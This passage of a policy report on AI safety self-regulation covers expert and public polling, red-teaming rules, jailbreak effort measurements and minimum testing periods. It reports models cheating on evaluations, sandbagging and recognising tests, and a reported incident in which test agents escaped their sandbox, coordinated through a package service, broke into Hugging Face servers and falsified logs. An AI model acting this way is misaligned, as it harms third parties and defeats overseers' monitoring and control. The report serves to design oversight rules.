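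The 2023 ranking shouldn't be given much weight, because 49 of the 50 practices got majority support and agreement averaged 85%. The only exception was notifying rival labs before a release. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised the scores. They defend it by arguing that a list of widely supported ideas is a starting point and that others can work out the details later. That is reasonable, but a body drafting rules in 2026 needs the details.

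The 2024 survey also asked experts to choose ten measures, which forced them to leave some out, so their choices rank the measures better than their agreement scores do. More than 40% of respondents chose model audits, risk assessments before release, and the reporting of safety incidents. Investment in safety did not make the final list of eight priorities, which was based on both agreement and how often experts chose a measure. Its agreement scores were similar to those of some measures on the list, so presumably fewer experts chose it. Experts seem to think that more safety spending would help, but that other measures should come first.

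Even the support for spending is for something vaguer than a fixed minimum. The 2023 statement concerns "a significant fraction of employees", which could mean a tenth of the staff or half, while Thomas's rule concerns revenue. A respondent could want more safety researchers and still think that requiring a fixed share of revenue is a bad way to get them, for instance because companies would relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

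Neither survey has an item on how long testing should last, so neither directly measures expert support for a minimum testing period. The closest item is a 2023 statement, which 94% agreed with, that outside scrutiny should increase with a model's capabilities. Schuett and colleagues say it is unclear what this would entail, but suggest it could mean larger red teams and more time for investigations.

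The word "audit" poses a similar difficulty. In 2023, far fewer experts strongly supported audits of a company's governance than audits of its models, and Illinois's compulsory audit is closer to a governance audit. Audits also vary in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four levels, and an expert who ticked "strongly agree" may have had any of them in mind. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during their survey, participants listed a lack of suitable criteria for judging model audits as one of the obstacles.

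For the 2024 ratings, respondents were also to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. This is a sensible way to compare measures, but it leaves out most of what is in doubt about self-regulation. The planned Standards Authority's rules would have neither legal force nor a regulator to oversee them, so the ratings don't show whether experts think an audit under those rules would work.

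Neither survey estimated what the measures would cost or tested whether they work. The figures reflect informed opinion, much of it from people who work in AI safety.

### Whether industry experts answer differently

Of the 51 respondents in 2023, 25 worked at AGI labs, and on average they rated the 50 practices more favourably than outsiders did. Their mean score was 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for people in think tanks and nonprofits. The test that found this difference significant pooled all the ratings, up to 50 from each person. One person's ratings are not independent of each other, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

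Lab staff and academics gave nearly the same scores to model audits (1.80 and 1.82) and external red teaming (1.76 and 1.82). They differed more on practices that would involve the government or stop work. Lab staff gave 0.55 to notifying a state body before a release, and academics gave it 1.45. For pausing training when a model shows dangerous capabilities, the scores were 1.36 and 1.91. Lab staff were much more supportive than academics of letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release (1.22 against 0.33). Lab staff seem to prefer supervision by peers to supervision by the state, as one would expect from an industry now designing its own standards body. But none of the differences on single items was statistically significant, and with 50 items some wide gaps will appear by chance.

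These lab employees are not representative of their companies either. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and the respondents who agreed to be named include several prominent safety researchers at Google DeepMind. A chief executive or a head of product might have answered differently. Only six people in the 2024 survey, or 7.9% of its sample, came from industry, too few to show whether this is so.

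Later expert surveys have asked more about dangers than about rules. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts' beliefs about risk and the arguments that change their minds, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts ranked the risks. No survey since 2024 appears to have asked experts to rate the five obligations again, so the available ratings predate the state laws and this year's break-ins by AI agents. A 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts is relevant to who should write the rules. Respondents' top concerns included regulatory capture, in which AI labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

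### Public support for testing and disclosure

The most direct polling on compulsory testing comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Mandatory safety testing before release was supported by 71% and opposed by 13%, with 72% support among both Democrats and Republicans. Asked to choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary. Only half of voters under 35 chose required review.

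The institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59%, for federal national-security testing, to 78%. The 78% came from a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation. The standards were described as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, which few people would vote against. The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, but that doesn't account for how its respondents, who came from online panels that people choose to join, may differ from other voters.

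Disclosure is even more popular. Verasight (2026), a polling company, surveyed 1,690 adults in June and found that 89% favoured making AI companies publish the results of all their internal safety tests, which goes further than the American state laws that require summaries. In the same poll, 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system it considered risky, and 69% would make AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Since more than two-thirds endorsed so drastic a transfer, a similar level of support for a testing rule may reflect a general wish to be tough on AI companies as much as a considered view of testing.

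According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language news report, 86% of respondents to Quinnipiac University's September poll would require AI companies to comply with independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 81% put safety above staying ahead in the race to innovate. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes the requirement as independent safety benchmarks that models would have to meet. By that description, the public backs a rule on outcomes, which Thomas's list lacks.

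None of these pollsters reported a question on red teaming, on a spending floor or on how many days testing should take.

### The pace of development

Polls on the speed of AI development are the nearest guide to whether the public would accept a minimum testing period, which would delay releases. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), the Associated Press reports an October survey with the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast".

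Other pollsters found similar results, with some spread. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, or 75% excluding the 16% of respondents who were not sure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. At the low end, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

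Age patterns are less consistent. Adults under 30 were more worried than those over 60 in the AP-NORC survey, while YouGov found younger adults slightly more likely to think the pace was about right.

Quinnipiac asked what should be done about the pace of AI development, and gave time to assess the safety of powerful systems as a reason for delay. Of the respondents, 30% would pause development, 47% would slow it, 14% would keep the present pace and 5% would speed up. In total, 77% favored some delay, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC survey. The difference may come from the mention of safety in Quinnipiac's question.

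CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, in which people wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A testing period that bound only American companies would make voters choose between slowing AI down and developing it faster than China, and the polls don't show which they would give up.

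### Who should write the rules

Voters' answers about who should oversee AI depend heavily on the options pollsters offer. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The three government options total 61%, although the industry was the most popular single choice. The AI Policy Institute offered only two options in June and got almost the same split, with 62% for government-led safety standards and 24% for company-led ones. In October, 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).

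More people hold industry responsible when they can name more than one responsible party. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 54% gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility and 51% gave it to the federal government, a gap within the poll's three-point margin of error. Holding a company responsible for safe products is different from wanting it to write the rules, though, and trust in the companies is low. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 43% in Verasight's survey thought AI firms design the regulations they propose to benefit themselves.

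No pollster appears to have asked whether people would accept a supervised SRO. The 80% figure that Thomas cites in arguing for one is the share of adults who want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. The CBS News respondents come closest to his position, since they wanted companies and government to share responsibility and doubted that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves. Their answers give some support to an industry body under an agency, but very little to one that answers only to its members.

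## Red-teaming requirements and what controlled tests show about them

Nearly every expert in the 2023 survey agreed that developers should commission outside red teams before releasing a model. The statement they endorsed did not specify what the teams should try to make the model do, how much access they should have or how long they should keep trying. A rule with the same wording would let each developer choose the least demanding option on all three.

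Some red teams try to defeat a model's safeguards, which include its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters on its inputs and outputs. Others turn the safeguards off and measure what the model can do without them, for instance by having it try to break into a simulated computer network. A developer that relies on safeguards needs both tests, because the second shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent.

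### What the rule has to fix

The table lists the details that determine whether a red-teaming rule constrains developers. For each one, it gives the shortcut a vague rule permits and wording an examiner could check. The figures in the last column are only examples.

| Detail | Shortcut under a vague rule | Wording an examiner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Test only the best-defended subject | A separate result for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and for actions outside the assigned task |
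| Attackers | Use staff with no experience of breaking models | Five people who have defeated a frontier model's safeguards before, and two specialists in the harm |
| Access | Offer the public chat window | The public version, a version without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning |
| Effort | Stop after a quiet afternoon | 200 expert hours for each harm, plus automated attacks |
| Version | Test an early snapshot | The model and filters as released, with a new test after any material change |
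| Result | File the findings and release anyway | Release waits if a team succeeds within a stated number of hours, until a fix survives a fresh attack |

The think tank IAPS (2024) advised the US government's standards institute to recommend simulating well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversaries. Developers accept some of the other details in principle. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside assessment should disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Disclosing these details lets readers see how weak a test was, but it doesn't prevent developers from running weak tests.

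### How long experts take to defeat a safeguard

The best measurements of red-teaming effort are in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI's testers, posing as attackers, found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse.

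But the effort testers needed has changed a great deal. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Testers got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than seven hours of expert work and a new attack, about 40 times as much effort. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

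A rule of "no successful jailbreak before release" would therefore have blocked every system in AISI's tests. A four-hour test would at least have distinguished the two systems, since a team could have broken the older one in that time but not the newer one. It would not have shown whether the newer system would last seven hours or seventy. The comparison covers only two systems, and it measures how often each complied with harmful requests, not whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

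The type of harm tested matters about as much as the model's generation. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives jailbreaking times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A developer required only to "red team the model" could truthfully report its result for biology and omit everything else.

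Davies adds that open models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has an open model's parameters can easily remove its training to refuse and turn off any separate filter, and the developer can't fix a copy it no longer controls. A red team testing an open model should therefore assume that its safeguards will be removed, and the decision to release should depend on what the model can do without them.

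Smarter models are not reliably harder to fool, so a developer can't count on greater capability to reduce the safeguard work each new release needs. AISI and the company Gray Swan AI analysed the results of the Agent Security Challenge, a public contest in which entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their operators' rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. A model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them.

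Testers could still bypass safeguards in 2026. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (its published account of the model's testing) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. In February AISI had introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, a threshold measured in human hours will become outdated, and a rule would need to count computing power as well.

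Capability test results already depend on the effort and computation put into the test. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the cap on the computation an agent may use changes both its measured ability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance. A developer could get a reassuring result by setting a low cap, so the rule would have to specify the cap.

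Red teaming can also improve a product when the testers have enough access. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises a collaboration in which AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's filters for Claude, with access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Their findings led Anthropic to change the filters' architecture. CAISI separately found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. These accounts come from the companies and agencies involved, but they describe specific repairs, which a certificate of testing would not show.

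### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

The cheapest way to comply with a red-teaming rule is to run a fixed list of known attacks. An examiner can reproduce the scores and compare them across companies, but they mostly measure whether the developer has seen the list.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt to each one. An adaptive attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results, and keeps and revises the most promising attempts. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their inventors' own tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

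The researchers also ran a human competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, which an attacker using a commercial product often cannot, so their results probably overstate what an outsider would achieve quickly. But a determined outsider has months, while a red team under a rule has days or weeks, so giving the red team extra information is a reasonable way to make up for the difference.

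Automated attacks are useful in red teaming because they can cover more ground than people. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The results of such tests still depend on the attacking program. In November 2026, AISI published a case study in which the choice of attack strategy made an evaluation of monitoring systems misleading. A rule designed for both breadth and depth would require automated attacks across every listed harm and skilled human testers for the most dangerous ones.

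The same problem arises when a developer retests after a fix. If it blocks the attacks in the red team's report and then replays them, it is running a fixed test that it has already prepared for. The GPT-5.6 rounds show why a retest needs new attempts by people who can change their approach.

### What 300 failed attempts can prove

If testers make 300 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard, and each has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1% this is about 5%, so 300 failures in a row are just about compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of 1%.

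Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after *n* failures and no successes is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At a 1% success rate, about 100 of every 10,000 attempts after release would succeed. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one expected success in 10,000 attempts, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

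Even these figures hold only if attempts are independent. If ten testers each try 30 variations on one idea, and the variations tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts provide little more information than ten independent attempts would. Ten independent failures are compatible with a success rate of 26%.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumption more seriously. In AISI's test of the better-defended system, hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, and then a single new method worked on a large share of requests. A sample of 300 attempts from the third hour might have supported an upper limit of 1% on the success rate, but that limit would have been far too low after the eighth hour. Attackers can also share what they find. Once someone publishes a working method, others can copy it, so thousands of the 10,000 attempts after release could succeed.

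A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk when attackers can keep trying. About one attempt in 30 succeeded in the Agent Security Challenge. If every attempt had the same odds, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

For safeguards, the more useful number is the effort before the first success, reported separately for each harm. The rule of three also applies to hours. If skilled testers spend 300 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the result is compatible with one discovery per 100 hours of work. This assumes that later hours are no more productive than earlier ones, but they often are, because the testers are learning.

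### Which results should delay a release

Experts have managed to break every system so far, so a release gate would have to tolerate some failures. The Cato Institute suggests that minor deficiencies could lead to provisional certification and a deadline for repairs, while heavier procedures would be reserved for blocking a release. If red teaming followed this approach, a jailbreak that took experts 50 hours might bring a deadline for a fix, while one that took 10 minutes would delay the release.

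Nobody has measured how much harm a given number of hours of resistance prevents, so the threshold would be a judgment. The argument for one is that AISI expects strong safeguards on the leading systems to delay misuse, though not prevent it forever, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare. An industry body would be tempted to set the threshold at what its weakest member already achieves. Using the best result any member has achieved for the same harm would require the others to improve, and the threshold would rise as safeguards improved.

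### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A model's behaviour can also distort red-team results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, analysed cyber tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated system. AISI counted it as cheating when a model took a shortcut that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

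These rates are lower limits, because AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed cases. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than capability. In one badly configured task that had no solution, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

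When asked, the models did not reliably acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it warns that fast release schedules may leave outside evaluators too little time for this.

Cheating on a test usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is more dangerous for a release rule because the model may reach the public with too few safeguards. In its 2025 trends report, AISI found that models could hide abilities when told to. Its automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging unprompted, though in a few cases a model recognized it was being tested and behaved differently. The search could have missed a model that sandbagged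 without writing about it.

Concealing a test from a capable agent is hard. In April 2026 AISI described an open-source agent that worked out the institute's name and an operator's identity from inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, despite countermeasures. Since a rule can't require a test that no model could recognise, it can instead require the developer to keep full transcripts, search them for signs of recognition and cheating, and report the results with and without the suspect runs.

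### How a test at OpenAI became an attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI break-in of July 2026, over which California is now suing, began as a capability test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

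OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, and each was meant to work alone. But they could all reach an internal service for installing software packages, which was connected to the internet. Agents used it to leave each other messages and then to get online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

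Difficult tasks drove much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

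Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, confirmed the main facts after spending six days at OpenAI and receiving more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents declined to take part in the attack, and a few objected on the board, but at the attack's height more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

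OpenAI says that in late May one of its internal teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the package service in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new routes.

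Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate and five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but was not running it on this test. The company calculates that the system's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

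Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. This left out the weeks when staff could have stopped the test, and a containment rule depends on knowing what happened then.

### Containment as part of the rule

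Like OpenAI, AISI has lost control of such a test. Later in July, it found agents acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models, in which AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

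Commercial testers have had failures too. Irregular, a testing contractor, reported in a review of its own work, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that a fictional company name in one of its tests happened to match a real internet domain. ITPro links Irregular's misconfigured test environments to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A containment duty that applied only to developers would not cover outside testers, who may run the same dangerous tests for several companies at once.

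The rule should cover every training run or test in which a model above a stated level of ability can use tools. A duty that applied only before release would have missed the OpenAI case, because the research model was never going on sale. OpenAI has adopted a similar threshold and now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or tested with tools.

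The incidents suggest that such a rule should ban indirect internet access through shared services as well as direct access, since OpenAI's agents had no direct connection. It should also require that separate runs have no common place to leave messages. OpenAI now argues for several independent barriers, assuming that a capable model may defeat any one of them. AISI will require its teams to justify internet access for each test.

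A test sealed off from the internet may understate what a model can do. AISI gave its agents open internet access because human attackers have it. For some work, OpenAI compromises by using a centrally controlled service that supplies stored web content. A rule could allow live access to a list of approved sites if the tester explained why the test needed it and someone watched the entire run.

Monitoring only helps if an alert leads someone to stop the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That default would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the staff who investigated saw what was happening and let the test continue. The rule should also keep a test stopped after an escape until the developer can explain the cause and show that the fix works against a new escape attempt.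 When OpenAI restarted in July, it fixed the known escape routes, but the restart lasted only about a day.

Testers should also have to show that each task can be solved by the permitted route, or else give the agent an accepted way to report that it is stuck. This would remove one common trigger for misbehavior, although AISI saw some agents misbehave even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

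Testers also need to be more precise about which safeguards they switch off. Measuring hacking ability requires removing filters that block hacking, but not necessarily instructions to stay within bounds. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100. A developer could leave such protections in place unless it showed that they reduced the ability it wanted to measure.

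The rule should require developers to report any action a model takes outside a test environment, whether or not it caused harm. The narrower definition in the state laws would probably not have covered either the OpenAI case or the AISI case.

### Checking that the red team did its work

To check a developer's red-teaming report after a release, an examiner needs a log of every attempt that records the time, the tester, the exact version of the model and its filters, the tester's access and the result. The examiner can then add up the hours to verify a claimed total, such as 200, and the developer can't leave out a week of unfavourable results unnoticed.

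The log has to be protected from the model as well as the company. In the Hugging Face case, agents researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts support recording tests from outside the agent's environment and storing the records where neither the agent nor the test team can edit them.

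Logs prove that a red team put in effort, but they are weak evidence of its skill. An examiner can measure skill by planting flaws, for instance by giving the team a copy of the system with ten known weaknesses. If the team finds eight of them and 12 genuine flaws, its detection rate is about 80%, which suggests that there are about 15 genuine flaws in all and that it missed three. AISI similarly checked its cheating monitor against cases that people had already identified, to estimate how many the monitor missed.

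The estimate depends on the planted flaws being about as hard to find as the real ones. They are probably easier, because someone had to think of them. Ten flaws is also a small sample, so a team that found all ten might still miss about a quarter of comparable flaws, by the same arithmetic as for ten failed attacks.

A developer can estimate how many flaws a red team missed, without inventing flaws for it to find, by having a second team repeat the search. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another, working separately, finds 10, including six of the first team's 12. The second team has found half of the flaws the first team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

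Estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two red teams' findings tends to give too low a figure, because both teams will find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Two teams with the same training and favourite methods would agree closely, but their agreement would show little about how many flaws remain. The second team should therefore come from a different organisation (the rules on audits should settle how to accredit and pay it) and should start without seeing the first team's findings. The self-regulatory body could keep the cost down by repeating only a random sample of tests, as long as no developer knew in advance which ones.

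## Minimum testing periods and what the record of releases shows

A red team needs several weeks with a model if it spends 200 hours on each harm, waits for a fix and then attacks again, but a developer racing its rivals has reason to offer only a few days. A minimum testing period would take that decision away from the developer. The 2026 proposals repeatedly use a figure of 30 days, but as a maximum rather than a minimum.

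### When the clock starts, stops and restarts

The minimum testing period should start when testers can use a near-final version of the model, with its main training finished and the filters and tools that customers will get. Testers also need a copy without safeguards and a usage quota large enough to run their tests. Under a looser rule, a developer could start the period with a snapshot saved partway through training and swap in the real model the day before launch, or limit testers to a hundred questions a day. Days when testers' access is down should not count.

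The testing period ends at release, so the rule also has to define release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both given models to selected partners before releasing them more widely. That can be a sensible precaution, but a developer that signed up 5,000 "partners", or called its launch a preview, would have paying users long before the testing period ended. A tighter definition would count a model as released once anyone outside the company could use it, apart from testers and a capped number of vetted partners.

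Deciding which changes should restart the testing period is harder, because a developer can now change a model a great deal without building a new one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. New tools can matter as much as training, as AISI's cyber tests showed. Restarting the period after every change would mean that a company that updated its model weekly could never release it, but if no change restarted it, the model on sale could be far more capable than the one tested.

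OpenAI's June blueprint calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation, but proposes none. Under one workable threshold, the testing period would restart if further training raised a dangerous-capability score by more than the normal variation between test runs, or if the developer added tools that let the model act in new ways. A narrower change, such as a stricter filter, would require rerunning only the tests it could affect.

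### Hassabis's 30 days and OpenAI's deadline

The 30 days in the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan are a maximum, so a company could hand over its model three days before launch. In the compulsory stage, testing would last until the model passed, so a developer whose model passed in four days could release it on the fifth. Hassabis sets no deadline for the standards body's decision, and a developer stuck in a queue would have no remedy.

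OpenAI's plan would set a deadline for CAISI and let a developer release its model if CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware. OpenAI does not suggest how many days the statute should allow. The duty to submit models would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, published a clause-by-clause markup of OpenAI's blueprint in June 2026. Khan's main objection to the lapse clause is that the duty would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, since a model would ship if CAISI was too busy to finish evaluating it in time. Even when CAISI finished on time, Khan argues, it would be closer to a government red team with a disclosure rule attached than to a gatekeeper, because it could publish a warning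 but not withhold permission for the release.

The clause still has a reasonable purpose. Without a deadline, an agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely by never finishing its work, and would never have to defend a refusal. Anthropic faced such an open-ended wait in June while it negotiated the return of its models. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which would give the tester more time but still limit the wait.

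The blueprint also contains a partial remedy, though OpenAI does not connect it to the lapse clause. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. If a model were released because CAISI ran late, agencies presumably could not use it until CAISI had finished. That would give the developer some reason to help CAISI finish, though perhaps not much if it has a large consumer business.

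| Design | Length of testing | When time runs out | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | A minimum, no number given | The developer may release | It must add safeguards or hold the model back |
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Up to 30 days | The developer may release | The developer decides |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | Until the model passes | No deadline stated | No release in the United States |
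| OpenAI | A statutory maximum, no number given | The developer may release without penalty | The developer decides and publishes its response |

Anthropic's plan for a government agency goes further than any of these, because the agency could also reverse a release, as Khan notes.

The planned Standards Authority would have no agency above it, so someone inside it would have to grant extensions and decide which changes restarted the testing period. If a board of member companies did this, each company would be ruling on its rivals' launch dates. Permanent staff with no stake in any member company would be better placed to make these decisions.

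### How long testers have had

The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to launch, got less than a week. One GPT-4 tester told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute that testing had become shorter, but said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

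The Future of Life Institute collected more systematic figures for its AI Safety Index, which compares eight developers and covers one leading 2025 model from each. The figures come from the companies' published documents and their answers to a survey.

| Model | Longest outside access before release | Deepest access | Version tested | Outside tests finished before wide staff use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
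| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | No duration given; AISI's access dated 22 September 2025 | Not stated | Early snapshot | Not stated |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | No refusal training, no filters | Early versions and launch candidates | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Filters off | A May preview | Not stated |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Over 5 weeks | No refusal training, no filters | Same version as released, for the final round | Yes |
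| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | Not stated | No refusal training, no filters | Not stated | Yes |
| Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | No outside testing mentioned | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Only Grok 4 clearly had more than 30 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have, and GPT-5 did not. If the longest access to GPT-5 lasted until its release, a 30-day minimum would have added nine to 16 days. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, a week after the date given for AISI's access.

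Each of these durations is the longest that any one evaluator had, so it may overstate the time most evaluators had. OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5, and eight of them could have had far less than two weeks. The companies also supplied most of the figures themselves. xAI reported the longest period but did not name its testers, so nobody outside the company can ask them whether they had five weeks. Google did not name its testers either.

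The definition of release matters for Google's entry. Its testers examined a preview that developers could already use in May 2025, before Google made the model generally available in June. The three to five weeks came "before deployment" only if a public preview does not count as deployment.

CAISI has published how many evaluations it has done, but not how long they took. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 by 5 May 2026, including some of leading models that had not been released. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. On the day of that announcement, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

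The 40 evaluations average about two a month since August 2024, when the first agreements began. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many models the developers released over the same period. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* points out that the agreements also cover testing after release, so some of the 40 may have come too late to affect a launch.

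CAISI's capacity to do more is uncertain. In May it still had no permanent legal standing, and a new director had just lost the job after four days. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would give it roughly $100 million a year. Running tests takes far less computing power than training a model, so Khan expects CAISI to be short of expert staff, whom developers can pay more, rather than computing power.

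### Use inside the company and OpenAI's pauses

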